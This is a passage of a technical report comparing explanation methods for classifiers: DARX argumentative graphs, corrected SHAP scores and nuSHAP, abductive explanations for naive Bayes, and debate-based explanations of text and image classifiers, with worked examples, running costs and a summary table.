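| c → e | c becomes − | falls from .60 to 0 | positive |

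The link from d to c was the one that link-by-link SHAP and LIME both got wrong.

The cost is low because a single run with V changed gives the new probabilities of all the variables that V feeds into. A variable with k possible values needs k − 1 extra runs, however many links leave it. If one prediction takes time t, and |Ω_V| is the number of values of V, the total is at most proportional to

$$t\cdot\sum_{V}|\Omega_V|$$

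The toy input takes six runs. A classifier with twenty features of ten values each would take 181 runs, while exact SHAP would evaluate more than a million coalitions.

Anyone who implements DARX has to decide whether other variables can respond when a feature changes. The formula in the paper lets them respond, but according to the accompanying explanation they stay as they are. The two readings agree in the original toy chain, because no variable there has both a direct and an indirect route to another. They would differ if the second toy classifier also took n directly as an input. Switching n would then flip c as well, unless c were held fixed, and the change in P(e = +) would mix n's direct effect with its effect through c. Holding c fixed seems the better choice, because the link from n to e is supposed to represent the direct effect alone.

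### Accurate links that form an inaccurate path

The following problem with paths is this report's own observation, not a published result. DARX's graph for the toy input shows h as a reason against c, and c as a reason for e. Both links are accurate, but a reader who follows the path from h to e will wrongly conclude that the healthy housing market lowers the probability of the external event. Switching h leaves P(e = +) at .60.

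This is again because the second classifier receives only the value of c, which is + either way. The same happens with every negative reason for a two-valued intermediate class. The class's current value has a probability of at least .5, and switching a negative reason raises that probability, so the class keeps its value and nothing downstream changes. Switching a positive reason may have an effect, as it does with n, but only if it lowers the probability enough to flip the class.

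If c has three values, for example a sharp drop, a mild drop or no drop in confidence, the path can even point the wrong way.

| | Sharp drop | Mild drop | No drop | Resulting value | P(e = +) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = + | .40 | .35 | .25 | sharp drop | .80 |
| h = − | .45 | .55 | 0 | mild drop | .30 |

Suppose that P(e = +) is also .30 after "no drop". For an input with h = +, DARX presents h as a reason against the sharp drop, because switching h would raise the drop's probability from .40 to .45. It presents the sharp drop, in turn, as a reason for e. This path suggests that switching h would make e more likely, but the switch would lower P(e = +) from .80 to .30.

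The remedy takes little extra computation. If the software runs the whole chain each time it changes a feature, it also obtains the new probability of e. It could print the change in that probability next to each feature, so that readers don't have to infer it from the arrows.

The user study by Albini and colleagues doesn't show how people read such paths, because its participants saw DARX graphs for a naive Bayes classifier, where every arrow runs straight from a feature to the class.

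### What DARX leaves out

The arrows in a DARX show the sign of each effect but not its size. Switching c changes P(e = +) by .60 and switching s changes it by .40, yet the graph gives each of them one arrow. The method already computes these differences, so leaving them out is a choice about presentation. Including them would add only one number per arrow for a two-valued variable.

The loss of features with mixed effects is more serious. DARX omits middle values, such as a medium blood value, even when a switch in either direction would change the probability a lot. On the German credit data, only about half of the features had the best or worst value for the predicted class, so a DARX would list about ten of an applicant's twenty features. The applicant could not tell whether a missing feature had no effect or effects in both directions. A third kind of arrow, for links that matter but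 have no fixed direction, would solve this, but the explanation would lose dialectical accuracy.

DARX also omits features that matter only jointly. For the loan applicant with two sufficient grounds for refusal, low income and a short credit history, it returns nothing.

DARX needs discrete variables and a structural description. It would run on a trivial description that links every feature directly to every class, which any classifier can have, but structural accuracy would then give no information about the model's interior. With a longer description, the graph can include irrelevant links, such as s → e in an answer about c. Keeping only the links on a path to c would prevent this.

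Albini and colleagues also raise a concern about manipulation, since people who know how a classifier works can exploit it. They present DARX as proof that their notions can be satisfied, and do not claim that it advances the explanation of Bayesian networks.

### SHAP scores based on guarantees

Corrected SHAP scores keep the Shapley formula but no longer use the expected output as the value of a coalition. According to *The Explanation Game*, the failures of SHAP described earlier come solely from using it. The replacement gives a coalition one of two values:

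$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every input that agrees with } x \text{ on } S \text{ has the same prediction as } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A coalition of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction. When features are added in random order, exactly one turns a coalition that doesn't guarantee the prediction into one that does, and a feature's score is the probability that it is that feature. Political scientists have measured voting power this way since Shapley and Shubik's 1954 work, in which the decisive voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

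Take the classifier "x₁ OR x₂" with both features true.

| Already known | Weight | v without x₁ | v with x₁ | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The score of x₁ is ½, and by symmetry x₂ has the same score. Ordinary SHAP gave them .125 each. Naive accuracy and DARX exclude both.

The main guarantee is that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that no abductive explanation contains it. This holds because a coalition that is sufficient for the prediction stays sufficient when features are added, so every difference in the Shapley formula is 0 or 1 and the differences cannot cancel out.

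- Suppose that S does not guarantee the prediction but S together with i does. Removing superfluous features from the larger set leaves an abductive explanation. It must contain i, since otherwise S would have been enough. So an irrelevant feature never makes a difference, and its score is 0.
- Suppose that i belongs to an abductive explanation. The rest of that explanation does not guarantee the prediction, and adding i does. This difference of 1 has a positive weight, so the score is above 0.

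In the four-class example where SHAP gave the only relevant feature a score of 0, that feature now scores 1 and the other two score 0. Renaming the classes doesn't change these scores, because the calculation never averages the classes.

For the toy input, the result depends on what counts as the same prediction. If only the label e = + has to stay the same, n scores 1 and the other features 0. If the probability has to stay at .60, s and n score ½ each. Létoffé and colleagues treat two numerical outputs as the same if they differ by at most a tolerance δ. With δ = .5, n would again score 1 and the other features 0. So someone has to choose δ, much as users of ordinary SHAP have to choose a background.

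*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that the corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the probability. Converting them into signed sets would make s a positive reason for e = +, although switching s raises the probability from .60 to 1. Corrected scores therefore measure how much a feature helps to keep the output unchanged, which is different from what DARX measures.

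They also don't always satisfy naive accuracy. A feature passes the naive test if it is in every abductive explanation of the output, but it gets a nonzero score if it is in at least one. These conditions are equivalent only when the output has a single abductive explanation, and the OR classifier's output has two.

Contrastive explanations, which Létoffé and colleagues define alongside abductive ones, help in such cases. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could change the prediction if they changed together, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. For the refused loan applicant, the set is income and credit history, so she would have to improve both. The naive test finds only contrastive explanations with one member, which is why DARX gives her no information.

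### Computing the scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that the new coalition values are at least as hard to compute as the old ones. Researchers have found polynomial-time algorithms for ordinary SHAP on some restricted families of models, meaning that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. These algorithms rely on expected values, so they don't work for the corrected scores. Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for computing the corrected scores exactly.

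Their tool, nuSHAP, instead samples random orders in which to add features and estimates each score as an average over those orders. If the check for a guarantee is exact, an irrelevant feature never receives credit, so its estimate is exactly zero however few orders the tool samples. This is an advantage over LIME, whose random errors give irrelevant features small nonzero coefficients.

An exact check is fast for several families of classifiers. For complex models, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, and treats a coalition of features as guaranteeing the prediction if every sampled input that matches it has the same prediction. The sample can be too sparse for this check to work. For example, if it is a training set of unrounded measurements in which no two cases share a value, any single feature matches only the case being explained, and so seems to guarantee the prediction. Whichever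 feature is added first then gets all the credit, so each of the m features scores 1/m.

Létoffé and colleagues compared how nuSHAP and SHAP rank features on eleven datasets, using 50 inputs for each tabular dataset and 20 for the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They measured agreement among the top five features with rank-biased overlap, which compares the two rankings' top feature, then their top two, and so on. They gave each comparison half the weight of the one before. Average overlap ranged from 0 on MNIST to .84 on the iris flower data.

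They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which is too strong for the smallest datasets. Iris has only four features. Under the measure's formula, identical rankings of four features score .94 and random ones average .41, so Iris's .84 is close agreement. On the datasets with dozens of features or more, the averages were between 0 and .43. Some of the disagreement there may come from ties, because features with a corrected score of zero have no order. Low overlap shows only that the tools differ, and the argument that SHAP is the one at fault depends on the proofs.

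The running times were practical. On MNIST, nuSHAP took an average of 48.9 seconds per input, compared with 281.3 seconds for SHAP. On iris, nuSHAP took 1.5 seconds and SHAP took almost no time. The comparison may favor nuSHAP because it reused the samples that SHAP had drawn.

### Abductive explanations for naive Bayes

Finding a single abductive explanation can be much easier than computing scores. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for two-class naive Bayes that does little more than sort the features.

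It works with the logarithm of the odds, in which each feature contributes a separate term. Let Γ be the total for the predicted class, which is positive. Let δⱼ be the most that changing feature j could take away from it. A set of features P guarantees the prediction if all the other features together cannot use up the margin:

$$\sum_{j\notin P}\delta_j<\Gamma$$

Fixing features in decreasing order of δⱼ until the inequality holds gives the smallest such set. Sorting n features takes time proportional to n log n.

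In the paper's example, a classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from her opinion of four stations. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4. The logarithms below are calculated from the probabilities in the paper and differ slightly from its rounded figures.

| Station | Opinion | Term for "young" | Most that a change could take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | likes | +3.46 | 6.42 |
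| 2 | dislikes | +2.94 | 5.89 |
| 3 | likes | −2.83 | 0 |
| 4 | dislikes | +1.16 | 2.48 |

Young listeners are rare, which contributes another −2.20. The total is 2.53, so the classifier predicts "young" with a probability of .93. If only station 1 is fixed, changes to the other features could lower the total by 5.89 + 2.48 = 8.37, which is enough to reverse the prediction. If station 2 is fixed as well, they could lower it by only 2.48, which is just less than 2.53, so the prediction holds. The explanation is therefore that she likes station 1 and dislikes station 2.

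DARX would list all four stations, with station 3 as a negative reason and the others as positive. It differs most from abductive explanations and corrected scores on station 4. If the listener changed her mind about that station, the probability of "young" would fall from .93 to .51. But the label would stay the same, so station 4 is in no abductive explanation and has a corrected score of zero. A user who cares about the confidence of the prediction would miss this important drop if they saw only those results.

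The example also shows why scores are harder to compute than explanations. For naive Bayes, the coalition values form a weighted voting game. The votes are the numbers in the last column, and a winning coalition's votes must total more than 12.26 (the sum of all the votes minus the margin). Exact Shapley values in such games are hard to compute in general, although dynamic programming can compute them when the votes are whole numbers of moderate size.

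Marques-Silva and colleagues also extended their method to list abductive explanations one after another with only a short delay between them. They tested it on 94,174 inputs from 37 datasets, and listing up to a million explanations never took more than 12 seconds per input. A single explanation took at most tens of microseconds, while SHAP took 99.58 seconds on average.

The average input had about 29,200 abductive explanations, too many to read. One way to condense them is to count how often each feature appears. On two of the datasets, SHAP's five highest-ranked features mostly overlapped with the five that appeared most often. This result is more favorable to SHAP than the later comparison with nuSHAP, though the classifiers and the measure were different.

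### Arguments about texts and images

Francesca Toni, one of the four researchers behind DARX, also co-wrote *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022). The paper applies the idea of features as arguments to a model that the DARX experiments did not include, a logistic regression that classifies texts by the word patterns they contain. In one example, "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant," the weights are +1.2 for a positive word, −.9 for "nothing" followed by a positive word, −.4 for "nothing", +.5 for "hot sausages" and −.1 as a constant. They add up to .3, so the probability of a positive review is .57.

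A plain list of weights puts the positive word "better" at the top, but "better" also triggers the −.9 weight. Replacing it with a neutral word would remove both weights and lower the probability to .50, while removing "hot sausages" would lower it to .45. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore draw arrows of attack and support between patterns, according to which pattern is more specific. They prove that the resulting graph always gives the same prediction as the model and satisfies several dialectical properties. The arrows are doubtful in terms of structural accuracy, because the regression only adds up its weights and does not compute any pattern from another. They do show that some patterns cannot change independently, which the plain list omits.

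Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, explain an image's label through a debate between two artificial agents. One argues for the class the classifier predicted, and the other for the runner-up. Their arguments are visual features from a codebook, a learned list of typical patterns for each class. A surrogate classifier learns to imitate the original using codebook entries. The agents take turns putting forward one feature, and each has a private classifier that scores the predicted label on the arguments that agent has accepted so far.

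The dialectical requirement governs how an agent takes in the other's argument. If A is the set of arguments that agent i already has and z is the new one, the agent computes

$$\Delta=q^{i}(A\cup\{z\})-q^{i}(A)$$

where qⁱ is its private classifier. It records z as an attack on the label if Δ is negative, and as a support otherwise. By construction, then, an attack never raises the agent's score and a support never lowers it.

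This is weaker than dialectical accuracy in several ways. The signs describe an agent's private classifier, which may differ from the image classifier. An argument with no effect counts as a support, so the debates can violate naive accuracy. The sign also depends on when the argument comes up, because Δ measures the effect of adding a feature to the current set, like a single term in the Shapley formula. The two agents may also give the same argument opposite signs, which Kori and colleagues illustrate with diners who disagree about whether pineapple counts for or against a pizzeria.

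They tested the debates on photographs of animal and human faces, measuring what they call correctness and completeness. Completeness is the share of images for which the surrogate, given the features from the debate, reproduces the classifier's prediction. For a normally trained DenseNet, it was .99 on animals and .96 on humans, compared with .54 and .59 for LIME. These results are good evidence that the debates contain enough information to recover the output, but they don't test the individual signs.

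Correctness compares the surrogate with the true labels, so it is a poor measure of how well the surrogate describes the model. In one test, Kori and colleagues trained a network on human faces after switching some of the labels at random. The network's accuracy was .61, and the surrogate's correctness was .91. If both figures refer to the same test labels, the surrogate must have disagreed with the network on at least 30% of the images, and this disagreement raised its correctness score.

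The next table compares the methods by the notions they guarantee, the information they lose and what they cost to run.

| Method | Notions satisfied | Information lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARX | all three | sizes, mixed effects, joint effects, effects along paths | at most one prediction per value of each variable |
| SHAP and LIME, link by link | structural | effects along paths | a separate SHAP or LIME calculation for each class variable |
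| Corrected SHAP scores | naive, if the output has only one abductive explanation | signs, changes that keep the output the same or within the tolerance, intermediate classes | no known polynomial-time exact method; sampling with many checks for guarantees |
| One abductive explanation, for naive Bayes | naive, under the same condition | signs, sizes, changes in probability that keep the label, alternative explanations | sorting the features once |
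| Debates about images | none guaranteed | the image classifier's own computation, which a surrogate replaces | training the codebooks, a surrogate and an agent for every class |
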